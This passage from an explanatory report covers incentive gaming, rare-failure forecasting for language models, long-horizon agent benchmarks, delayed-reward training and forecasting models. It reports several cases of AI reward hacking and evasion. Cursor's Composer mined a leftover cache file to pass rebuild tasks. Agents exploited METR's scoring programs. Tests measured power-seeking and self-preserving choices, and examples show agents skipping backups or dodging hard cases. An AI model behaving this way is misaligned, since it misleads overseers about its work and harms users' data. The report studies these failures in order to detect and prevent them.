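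The theorem covers any series of returns at or above the benchmark. If the skilled manager multiplies the benchmark's return by x₁ in the first year, x₂ in the second and so on, the mimic can reproduce the record with a probability of at least 1/(x₁x₂…x_T), without knowing how the skilled manager does it. Under any contract whose fees are never negative, the mimic also expects to earn at least as large a fraction of the returns he delivers as the skilled manager does.

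A single year is enough to show the reason. Either manager receives a fee f for reporting x. The skilled manager always earns f and delivers x. The mimic earns f with probability 1/x, so its average fee is f/x, and it delivers 1 on average. The ratio of average fee to average value delivered is therefore f/x for both.

In dollars, the mimic earns less than the skilled manager because the mimic's fund grows less on average. Foster and Young give a ten-year example with a $100 million fund, a safe return of 5 percent and the usual hedge fund fee of 2 percent of assets plus 20 percent of the excess return. The mimic expects to earn a little over $40 million and the skilled manager over $80 million.

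### What deferral and penalties can fix

Suppose the manager receives the 20 percent bonus only at the end of the ten years. If the mimic's fund survives, it has grown to $352 million, and his bonus is $43.3 million. But the fund has a 61.4 percent chance of crashing by then, so his expected bonus is $16.7 million, not the $43.3 million that the working paper gives. The strategy is still attractive because he also expects about $24 million in management fees and has put none of his own money at risk. A longer delay makes a crash more likely, but it also makes the bonus larger if the fund survives.

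Deferring a bonus works when the loss is certain to occur before the bonus is paid, as with the cancellations that erased the sales agent's early lead by the third week. Clawbacks, which recover bonuses already paid, also work against losses that are certain to occur in time. When the loss is rare, both methods help only if it happens to occur in time.

Requiring the manager to invest in the fund fails for another reason. The options are fairly priced, so his stake loses nothing on average.

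Any penalty harsh enough to keep out all the mimics who care only about expected earnings also keeps out the skilled managers. Suppose each manager must deposit $10 million, which he forfeits if the fund crashes, and the safe return is zero. A skilled manager could have turned that deposit into $25.9 million over the ten years, so he will sign only if his fee exceeds $15.9 million. The mimic has a 61.4 percent chance of losing the deposit, an expected loss of $6.14 million, and a 38.6 percent chance of collecting the fee, so he too will sign only if the fee exceeds $15.9 million. Mimics who dislike risk can spread it over several funds with independent bets.

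Investors can avoid this problem by looking at more than returns. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* concludes that postponed bonuses and clawbacks won't prevent gaming unless managers also disclose their positions and strategies. An investor who can see that a fund has sold 110 million options doesn't have to wait for a crash to learn that the fund is risky.

One-sided bonuses can be expensive even without fraud. If one fund gains 100 and another loses 60, a 20 percent bonus on the first fund's gain takes half of the combined profit of 40. Ben-David, Birru and Rossi (2020), in *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, studied nearly 6,000 funds between 1995 and 2016 and found that investors paid about half of gross profits in incentive fees, although the contractual rate was below 20 percent. This result can't be used to estimate how many managers were mimics, since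 honest managers lose money too.

### Which assumptions apply to a trained model

The theorem depends on a market where the mimic can buy any record he wants at a fair price. A model has no such market, so it isn't guaranteed to be able to match an arbitrary score. But it may have a cruder way to get frequent small gains at the risk of a rare large loss. For example, an agent that skips backups saves time on nearly every task and occasionally destroys somebody's data. Training can reinforce this behavior without any intent to deceive, as long as the score includes the time saved and the loss never occurs during training.

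The argument about penalties mostly doesn't apply to AI training. A skilled manager can turn down a harsh contract, but a model can't decline to be trained, so the developer can make the penalty as large as necessary. Developers can also run far more trials than an investor. A thousand one-year runs of the 1 percent strategy would contain about 120 losses, enough for training to discourage the strategy. If the loss came once in a million months, those runs would have only a 1.2 percent chance of containing one, so the penalty would probably never be applied, whatever its size.

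Disclosure also works well for AI agents. A developer who reads an agent's commands can notice a missing backup on the first day, much as a reviewer can recognize a fragile design before it breaks.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

A safety test may use a few hundred or a few thousand queries, while a deployed model can receive billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures during deployment from a test in which none occurred. They use the elicitation probability, the chance that a particular query produces the unwanted behavior. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.1 percent. One sample would probably miss the failure, but repeated sampling, or the model's own output probabilities, can be used to estimate how likely it is.

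Extreme-value theory describes how the largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues apply it in four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the fraction of queries that score above ψ.
4. To forecast the worst of n queries, set S to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back to a probability.

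The straight line means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. For example, suppose the elicitation probability is one in a million for the worst query in 100 and one in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so the factor is two-thirds. The forecast probability is 0.2 percent for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7 percent for the worst in 100,000.

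In the main experiments, researchers asked Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 100,000 generated queries for each. In another set, they varied the standing instructions given to a model and measured how often it chose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

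| Quantity forecast | Average error, orders of magnitude | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst harmful query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of harmful queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Share of standing instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

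An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but 72 percent of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of 10. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these misses concern tiny probabilities, where even a large relative error can be harmless. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and the method underestimated the worst query 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline.

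In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time. That accuracy is useful for deciding where to test further, but a developer would want it to be higher before ruling out a catastrophic failure.

Because the line depends on ten queries, a few unusual ones can tilt it. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries when old ones stop working. The method extrapolates over the number of queries rather than over time, so it can't forecast delayed harm unless the checker can detect the danger in the answer itself.

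### Trading over two decades

Some failures depend on conditions that a short test doesn't include. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed published tests of trading agents built on language models. Most covered between three months and two years, and several used fewer than ten stocks. A six-month test is so short that the best of three worthless strategies would have an expected Sharpe ratio above 1.

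Li and colleagues repeated one of these tests, which ran from October 2022 to April 2023, and then extended it to 2004–2024, or as far back as each stock had data. They also ran the agents on stocks chosen by fixed rules, including some that were later delisted. The table gives Sharpe ratios for two agents, FinMem and FinAgent, and for buying and holding the stock. The six-month figures are for agents running on GPT-4o-mini.

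| Test | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, six months | −0.34 | 0.93 | 1.39 |
| Netflix, six months | 1.33 | 1.70 | 0.49 |
| Tesla, long period | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Netflix, long period | 0.62 | 0.29 | −0.51 |
| 91 randomly selected stocks | 0.32 | −0.25 | 0.09 |
| 84 stocks with strong recent returns | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

FinMem's original paper had reported 2.68 for Tesla, which means much of the advantage had disappeared before anyone extended the test. Over the longer period, the advantage was nearly gone even for Tesla. On randomly selected stocks, FinMem lost 0.1 percent a year while buying and holding earned 6.7 percent. The agents were too cautious in rising markets and took heavy losses in falling ones, and a six-month window may contain only one kind of market.

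The result probably overstates the agents' ability. Li and colleagues gave each agent only the news and prices available at the time, but the underlying language models' training data may have covered later events.

### Code that the agent has to extend

Coding benchmarks usually end when the program passes its tests, before poor design has made the next feature harder to add. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents repeatedly extend their own code, across 36 problems with three to eight stages each and 196 stages in all. An agent might first write a search tool for Python files, then add support for other programming languages, and later add automatic corrections. At each stage, it receives the new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the previous conversation or the hidden tests.

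None of the 15 models finished a problem with every stage correct. The best, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests in 14.8 percent of stages. It passed the tests for the newly requested features in 28.1 percent, so nearly half of those stages failed because something from an earlier stage didn't work.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how far complexity had piled up in a few functions. They give each function a weight,

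weight = number of independent paths × √(lines of code)

and define erosion as the share of total weight in functions with more than 10 paths. Suppose one function has 12 paths and 100 lines, for a weight of 120, and ten others each have 3 paths and 16 lines, for a combined weight of 120. Erosion is then 50 percent.

Erosion rose in 77 percent of the agents' runs. It averaged 0.68 across all stages, compared with 0.34 in 473 human-maintained Python projects. In one run, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The comparison with human projects is rough, because public projects that survive long enough to study are probably better than average, and a stage is not the same amount of work as a human code change.

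Telling the agents to avoid common kinds of bad code reduced GPT 5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages the model passed in full also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 percent. Such prompts mostly made the code cleaner at the start, and it still deteriorated afterward. Orlanski and colleagues did not test whether erosion caused later failures, and the harder requirements at later stages could explain some of them.

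### More steps in the same task

A cleaner way to study length is to keep the kind of step constant and add more of them. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, did this with nine models on four artificial tasks and analyzed 10,664 runs. In one task, the agent had to inspect each link in a hidden chain to find the next. The table shows the share of successful runs for four of the models.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
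|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |

A four-step test would have given the first three models perfect scores. The results in the last row improve between 4 and 16 steps, which suggests the figures may be noisy. Every figure in the full table is close to a multiple of one-fifteenth, so each may come from only 15 runs. The models are also old or small, and current agents can handle much longer tasks.

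On the three other tasks, Mittal tested whether long histories caused the decline. Shortening the history the model could see made performance fall faster as steps were added. Giving all the instructions at once lowered performance overall, but the rate of decline with added steps stayed about the same. This suggests that the number of dependent operations matters more than the amount of text, at least for these models.

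Mittal argues that success follows a geometric law, r^H, where r is the reliability of one step and H is the number of steps. With the stated average reliability of 0.61, this law gives a success rate of 2 percent over eight steps, but the study's projection based on it is 42 percent. Averaging separate curves for strong and weak models could produce a figure like that, but then 0.61 would be a poor estimate of any particular agent's reliability.

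### When longer tasks are just more work

An agent that completes each of four independent repairs 80 percent of the time will complete all four only 41 percent of the time, so its lower score on the long task doesn't show that later repairs became harder. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) object in *Benchmarking the Residual* that many long benchmarks can't distinguish this compounding from failures caused by the length of the run.

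They propose testing the agent on each stage separately. Each test starts from a state in which the earlier stages are complete. If qᵢ is the success rate on stage i, the expected success on the whole task is the product of the stage rates:

P_expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The horizon residual compares this with the success rate when the agent does the whole task itself:

residual = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

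If the agent completes all four repairs 10 percent of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10) = 1.41, so the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as expected. A residual of zero means compounding accounts for the result. A negative residual may mean the agent recovers from its mistakes or learns something useful as it works.

This reasoning, applied roughly to Mittal's chain task, leaves much unexplained. If the second eight steps went as well as the first, Qwen2.5-72B would complete all 16 steps 0.87² = 76 percent of the time, but it managed 13 percent. DeepSeek-V3 would complete them 45 percent of the time, but it managed 27 percent. These gaps aren't proper residuals, because nobody tested the later steps from a clean start, but Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third.

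Peng and colleagues provide a more direct comparison using ChainSWE, a benchmark of 304 software bugs arranged in 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9 percent of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, but 36.5 percent when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Both figures are averages per bug, so the need for several successes in a row can't explain the gap.

The residual depends on the choice of starting state and doesn't identify the cause, because a clean start may remove the agent's bad code, long conversation history and confusion about the goal all at once. The multiplication is also unreliable when the agent can solve a problem in several ways, since its own solution to one stage may not fit the prepared start of the next. Small samples add further uncertainty. With 50 trials of each repair and 50 of the full task, the 95 percent interval around 1.41 runs from about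 0.5 to 2.3, which corresponds to a shortfall by a factor of 1.7 to 10.

Anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent still needs the raw success rate, because four failed repairs are just as bad for the customer if the errors merely compounded. The residual is more useful for finding damage that short tests miss. If the first repair passes its own tests but leaves a defect that breaks the third, the first stage looks successful and the residual rises.

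### The shortage of long tasks

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, summarizes progress with a time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) treats the rapid growth of this time horizon as a reported measurement rather than a law, partly because success on benchmark tasks may not carry over to messier work.

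The test's tasks are also becoming too short to measure the best agents. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that its current tasks can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Adding longer tasks is expensive because someone has to write each one and skilled people may need days to complete it.

Testing an agent on only a few long tasks gives an imprecise estimate of its success rate. If it completes 5 of 10, the 95 percent interval runs from about 24 to 76 percent, so its time horizon might be well above or well below the length of those tasks.

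METR must also choose how to count runs in which the agent cheats. Suppose an agent passes 7 of 10 long tasks, but 3 of those passes come from exploiting the scoring program. Its success rate is 70 percent if METR counts those 3 runs as successes, 40 percent if it counts them as failures and 57 percent if it leaves them out. The estimated time horizon is longer than these tasks under the first and third methods and shorter under the second. METR's June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also varied depending on how it counted cheating, and METR did not consider them robust.

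## Training on rewards that arrive late

A long test can reveal late harm, but training on late outcomes takes a lot of data because each outcome also reflects everything else that happened before it. Suppose that one action at the start of an episode raises the return by 1, while each of the episode's 100 steps adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in the return then has a standard deviation of √100 = 10. Averaging over 400 episodes reduces this to 10/√400 = 0.5, which makes the effect two standard errors in size if the developer already knows the average return without the action. Otherwise, the developer needs 800 episodes with the action and 800 without it to reach the same precision.

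With H steps, noise of σ per step and an effect of size D, the first figure becomes

n = 4Hσ²/D²

Ten times as many steps require ten times as many episodes, and an effect half as large requires four times as many.

Late rewards also slow training, even when episodes run in parallel. A developer can run 400 episodes at once, but training needs many updates in sequence, and each should use results from a recent version of the model. If the outcomes for each update take six months to arrive, 100 updates take 50 years.

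### Replacing part of the wait with a prediction

The simplest estimator is the return over the full episode. It has no bias, but it contains all the noise. Temporal-difference (TD) learning keeps only the next reward, r_t, and replaces the rest with the agent's value estimate v for the next state:

r_t + γv(S_{t+1})

An n-step return waits for n rewards before it switches to the prediction:

r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γⁿ⁻¹r_{t+n−1} + γⁿv(S_{t+n})

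Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) blends these options. It starts with the TD error, which measures how much better or worse a step went than v predicted, and adds up later errors with shrinking weights:

δ_t = r_t + γv(S_{t+1}) − v(S_t)

A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

With λ = 0, only the first error counts. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave the full return minus v(S_t).

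The table applies these estimators to the 100-step example with γ = 1. If v is accurate, it reflects the action's benefit immediately. The last column assumes instead that v does not reflect the benefit, which arrives as a reward of 1 on the final step.

| Estimator | Episodes needed if v is accurate | Share of the benefit detected if v misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Full return | 400 | 100% |
| GAE, λ = 0.99 | 174 | 37% |
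| GAE, λ = 0.95 | 41 | 0.6% |
| 10-step return | 40 | 0% |
| One-step TD | 4 | 0% |

The figure of four episodes is too low, because the agent first needs enough experience to make v accurate. One-step TD moves information about a late reward back by one step per episode. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward 100 steps away, the value estimate at the start takes about 1,000 episodes to reach half its correct value. If the learning rate instead shrinks as in a simple average, each extra step of delay multiplies the number of episodes by about 2.7. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar result, that the number of updates needed to correct the bias grows exponentially with the delay.

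Training can also exploit errors in v. Suppose a coding agent can produce a plain draft that succeeds 60 percent of the time or a polished one that succeeds 30 percent of the time. If polished drafts mostly came from good runs in the past, v may be 0.9 for polished drafts and 0.6, the correct value, for plain ones. One-step TD then favors the polished draft by 0.3, while full returns favor the plain one by 0.3. As failures come in, v falls for polished drafts until training no longer favors them. But if results take six months, training can reinforce polish for six months before the first correction, and if every run stops before its result is known, v is never corrected.

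Algorithms that pick the action with the highest estimated value add another optimizer's curse, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Temporal-difference (TD) learning then passes this overestimate back to the value estimates of earlier states.

### Moving the reward to the step that earned it

Working out which earlier actions caused a later reward is the problem of credit assignment. RUDDER turns it into a prediction task:

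1. Collect complete episodes and record their returns.
2. Train an LSTM, a neural network that keeps a memory of the sequence it has read, to predict the final return after every step.
3. Give each step a new reward equal to the change in the prediction.
4. At the end, add a correction equal to the actual return minus the last prediction.
5. Train the policy on the new rewards, and keep updating the LSTM with new episodes.

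For example, suppose an agent receives a single reward of 1 for winning a game after four moves:

| Step | Predicted return after the step | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Move 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Move 3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Move 4 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Final correction | – | 0.3 |

The new rewards still add up to 1. Because the totals match in every episode, the same policies remain optimal even if the LSTM predicts badly. With an ideal predictor, no action changes the expected size of later rewards, so the agent can judge an action by averaging its immediate new reward. That would cut the 400 episodes in the earlier example to four.

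The final correction also limits exploitation. If an action raises the prediction by 0.5 without improving the result, the correction subtracts 0.5 at the end. But a training method that uses only the immediate new reward leaves out this correction, so a policy can again gain reward by exploiting the predictor's errors.

The predictor can also fail by ignoring early actions. If the last screen of a game shows the score, a network can predict the return from that screen alone and give no credit to the moves that produced it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues address this by giving the LSTM the differences between consecutive states. They prefer an LSTM to a network without memory because an LSTM's successive predictions tend to share the same errors, which cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next.

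On three artificial tasks, RUDDER learned much faster than the standard methods at every delay tested. In one task, the agent has to defuse a bomb. It receives a small penalty for every step toward the bomb and is rewarded for defusing it only at the end of the episode. Results on 52 Atari games were more mixed. RUDDER learned faster than a strong baseline on 32 games and finished with higher scores on 29. If each method were equally likely to score higher on any game, RUDDER would still win at least 29 about a quarter of the time. The improvement was largest on four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected for their delayed rewards, which is where the method should help, though they averaged only three training runs per game. They acknowledge that the LSTM works poorly on very long sequences, and they processed the Atari games in chunks of 500 frames.

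Later methods simplify the redistribution. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one method that divides the return equally among all steps, so an action gains credit when it appears more often in high-return episodes than in low-return ones. Another method fits a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the return, and a third does this with random subsets of the steps.

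### Credit in very long agent runs

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so when a run of several hundred thousand tokens succeeds, training reinforces its mistakes along with its good decisions. In their survey of long-running agents, Chen and colleagues find that a single final reward becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by creating signals for individual steps. For example, a process reward model scores each step as the agent works.

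Scoring intermediate steps can create new hacks. If finishing a task earns 1 and every useful-looking step earns 0.1, an agent that finishes in five steps earns 1.5, but one that takes 20 useful-looking steps without finishing earns 2. Rewarding the change in the estimated chance of success, as RUDDER does, is safer because an agent that keeps returning to where it started earns nothing overall. Chen and colleagues warn that the signals used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may rest on the same assumptions about progress. If they do, the evaluation would miss hacks that exploit those assumptions.

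Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to correct one turn of a long run:

1. Find a turn where the model could have done better.
2. Insert a short hint into the text that the model had in front of it at that point.
3. Compute the model's token probabilities with the hint. This version is the teacher.
4. Compute the probabilities without the hint. This version is the student.
5. Add a loss, based on KL divergence, that moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's for that turn only.

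Suppose the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, receives an error message and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The error hardly affects the final reward. But if a hint listing the available tools lowers the probability of the bad call from 30 to 2 percent, the model can be trained directly to reproduce that change without the hint. Training on the reward for the whole run continues at the same time. Cursor used this method for several behaviors, including coding style and communication, but doesn't report how much of Composer 2.5's improvement came from it.

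The method needs a person or program that can identify the bad turn and write a useful hint. This is easy when the problem is a missing tool, but hard when it is a design decision that will cause trouble in six months. The model has less to exploit because it is copying the version of itself that saw the hint instead of maximizing a score, but a misguided hint will teach the wrong behavior just as efficiently.

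Composer still hacked its rewards when the same project used outcome rewards. To create some tasks, Cursor deleted a feature from a working program and asked Composer to rebuild it. In one run, Composer found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function signature. Cursor used monitoring agents to examine the runs and diagnose such cases, since a program rebuilt this way can pass the same tests as one rebuilt without the shortcut.

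### Outcomes that are pending or never arrive

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options whose average rewards are unknown, such as which offer to show a customer. When rewards are delayed, the learning algorithm stores each choice and adds the reward later, but it still needs a rule for counting choices whose rewards haven't arrived.

Suppose that customers have a month to buy, and that 40 percent of eventual purchases come in the first week. Offer A went to 100 people a week ago and has produced 12 purchases. Offer B went to 100 people more than a month ago and produced 25. Treating pending customers as nonbuyers makes B look twice as good. A delayed-feedback bandit can adjust for age:

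estimated rate = purchases so far / sum of F(age) over all customers

F(age) is the share of eventual purchases that arrive by that age. The estimate is 12/(100 × 0.4) = 30 percent for A and 25 percent for B. A's standard error is about 8 percentage points, which is larger than the 5-point gap, so the learner should keep trying both. The adjustment can also be gamed with an offer that merely persuades people to buy sooner. Such an offer gets credit for later purchases that will never happen, unless the learner estimates F separately for each offer.

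Some outcomes never arrive. Whether it is safe to drop them depends on whether the policy can influence which ones are missing. Suppose a support agent earns 1 for each solved case and −1 for each failure. A direct policy handles 100 cases and solves 70. An evasive policy sends the 40 hardest cases to another department, where they all fail without leaving a record, and solves 54 of the other 60.

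| Treatment of unrecorded cases | Direct policy's average | Evasive policy's average |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Score them 0 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Score them −1 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

Dropping missing cases rewards the agent for evasion, as Cursor discovered with Composer's invalid tool calls. Giving them a neutral score is better, but the agent still gains by evading any case with less than a 50 percent chance of success. Scoring them all as failures removes the incentive, but it also penalizes the agent for referring cases that belong elsewhere. A fairer method is to follow up a random 10 of the 40 missing cases and count each result four times.

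*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains small language models to predict real events. The system asks 500 questions a day, stores the model's searches and forecasts, and looks up the answers the following evening. Over five days, an average of 35.65 percent of the questions had no answer on schedule. The system discarded them, though Han and colleagues acknowledge that some could have been answered a few days later. The model's forecasts don't affect which answers are missing, so it has no incentive to cause missing answers. But if answers are more likely to be missing for postponed events, the model may learn to overestimate how often scheduled events happen on time.

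### Rewards earned by an older model

By the time a late reward arrives, training may have changed the model. In Han and colleagues' system, the model makes new forecasts at 20:00 and starts training on the previous day's results at 20:30, so the model has been updated about once between making a batch of forecasts and receiving the rewards for it. Cursor's five-hour cycle avoids most of this problem, but at that pace, a six-month wait for an outcome would mean more than 800 new versions of the model between an action and its reward.

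Importance weighting adjusts old data by the factor

new model's probability of the response / old model's probability of the response

If the old model gave an answer 10 percent of the time and the new one gives it 2 percent of the time, the answer gets a weight of 0.2. This weighting gives correct estimates on average, but the weights can be very large, which makes the estimates noisy. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1 percent more likely, the response gets a weight of about 21,000. Capping the weights controls the noise but introduces bias. Weighting also can't account for answers that the old model never gave.

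### Training on questions about the future

A developer can train a model to forecast without waiting for events to happen. The developer asks about events that happened after the model's training data ended, shows it only earlier news and scores the forecast immediately. This works because a forecast normally doesn't affect the event, so any number of forecasts can be scored against one outcome. The same method doesn't work for an agent that acts in the world, because the record contains only the result of the action somebody actually took.

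Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. A second set of experiments added about 100,000 generated questions. For each Polymarket question, they chose a random date while betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score:

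R = −(p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the true probability is q, the average loss is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when the forecaster reports q. The second term is noise that no forecaster can remove. For events with a true probability of 60 percent, it takes about 384 questions to show at two standard errors that forecasts of 60 percent beat forecasts of 70 percent.

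Standard GRPO made the model overconfident, because dividing by the group's standard deviation erases the difference between small and large errors. Suppose an event has a 90 percent chance of happening, and half of the model's forecasts are 0.9 and half are 1. The forecast of 1 scores 0.005 above the group mean if the event happens and 0.095 below it if the event doesn't. Its average advantage is 0.9 × 0.005 − 0.1 × 0.095 = −0.005, so training rightly discourages it. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the two advantages to +1 and −1, which raises the average to +0.8, so training encourages the forecast of 1 instead.

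In one GRPO model, 39.3 percent of forecasts fell within 10 points of 0 or 100 percent. Without the division, that share was 7.9 percent, but some answers turned into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such answers, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

They tested the models on 1,265 later questions. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. ReMax is another training algorithm that skips the division, and the ensemble combines seven ReMax forecasts.

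| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax ensemble | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Only the ensemble was significantly more accurate than o1, and the betting market was far more accurate than any model. In a simulation, the ensemble still earned $52 on bets costing $433. Almost all the profit came from questions the market priced between 40 and 60 percent.

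Information from after the forecast date could make such results meaningless. Turtel and colleagues took several precautions:

- The model saw each question once, in date order, because repeated passes let it memorize outcomes.
- Every forecast date in the test came after the last training question had resolved.
- OpenAI's o3 model looked for news that revealed later events, and the researchers removed the affected test questions.
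- The test included only questions whose original closing date had passed.

The last rule prevents selection bias. A question such as "Will the minister resign by December?" can resolve in June only if the minister has resigned, so a set of questions resolved by June overrepresents resignations.

Leaked answers can also ruin training. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated questions from news articles and found that over 40 percent of those selected contained the answer. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made their model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training improved the model once they removed the leaks. They also let the model retrieve only news articles published at least a month before a question's resolution date.

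Their reward gave the model little reason to guess when it was unsure. The model named an answer and gave a probability q that it was right, scoring 1 − (1 − q)² if it was and −q² if it wasn't. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right, reported as q = 0.1, scored only 0.01 on average, compared with zero for answering "Unknown" with q = 0. The trained model answered "Unknown" about 40 percent of the time. Adding 1 point for a correct answer raised the average score of that guess to 0.11 and reduced "Unknown" answers to about 4 percent.

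*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate, fixed model to determine outcomes. That model never sees the forecasts, so its errors can't depend on what the forecaster writes. Training on 5,120 questions improved a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus. A model seven times as large scored 0.211. The forecasting company Mantic reports a similar gain for a larger model in a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines, *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. That model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale where always answering 50 percent scores 0. Mantic found the Brier score more stable than a logarithmic one, possibly because its penalties are bounded. If an event happens after a forecast of 0.1 percent, the Brier score penalizes the forecast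 by about 1 point and the logarithmic score by 6.9.

All of these projects collected the background information before training. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let the model run its own searches during training. They blocked betting sites, removed results dated after the cutoff and had another model check what was left. Filtering is harder here than with fixed headlines, because a policy that controls its searches could learn which ones get past the filter. Failing to submit a forecast scored 0.55, while answering 50 percent guaranteed 0.75, so the model could always score higher by answering. The share of questions it answered rose from 79 to almost 100 percent, and its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128.

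Afifi and colleagues emphasize that the trained model beat Claude Opus 4.5, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 on 265 questions. But always answering 50 percent would have scored better, at 0.25, so neither model's forecasts were useful on average. When models could see the market price, they scored between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's 0.189. In FutureWorld, accuracy generally improved over eight days of training, but the models could search betting sites, so some of the gain may have come from learning to look up the odds.

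FutureWorld asks about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't leak to the model, but the reward again has to wait until the questions resolve, which happens within about a day. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) avoids the wait by using the current market price as the correct answer for 512 Polymarket questions. The price is available immediately and is less noisy than a single yes-or-no outcome, but a model trained to match it will also learn the market's mistakes.

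## Predicting long-term outcomes from early signals

A market price can substitute for an outcome that isn't known yet, but there is no market for whether a particular user will still find an assistant useful in six months. Developers can instead use a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts the later outcome, such as clicks or return visits in the first week. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. It reports that experiments typically last between three days and three months, although the companies care mainly about quarterly or annual results.

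### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early signals into one prediction. Their method needs two sets of data. The historical data contain the early signals and the late outcome, but not who received the change under test. The experiment shows who received the change and how the early signals responded, but it ends before the late outcome arrives. The calculation has three steps:

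1. In the historical data, fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early signals and each person's earlier characteristics. This prediction is the surrogate index.
2. Compute the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treatment group's.

Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In past data, the chance of graduating is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra mathematics point and 0.3 percentage points higher for each extra reading point. The predicted effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

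This equals the true average effect if three assumptions hold:

- Assignment to the change was as good as random, which a randomized experiment guarantees.
- The change affects the late outcome only through the early signals (surrogacy). Among people with the same signals, those who received the change then do no better or worse later than those who didn't.
- The historical relation still holds (comparability). People with the same signals have the same average outcome in both sets of data.

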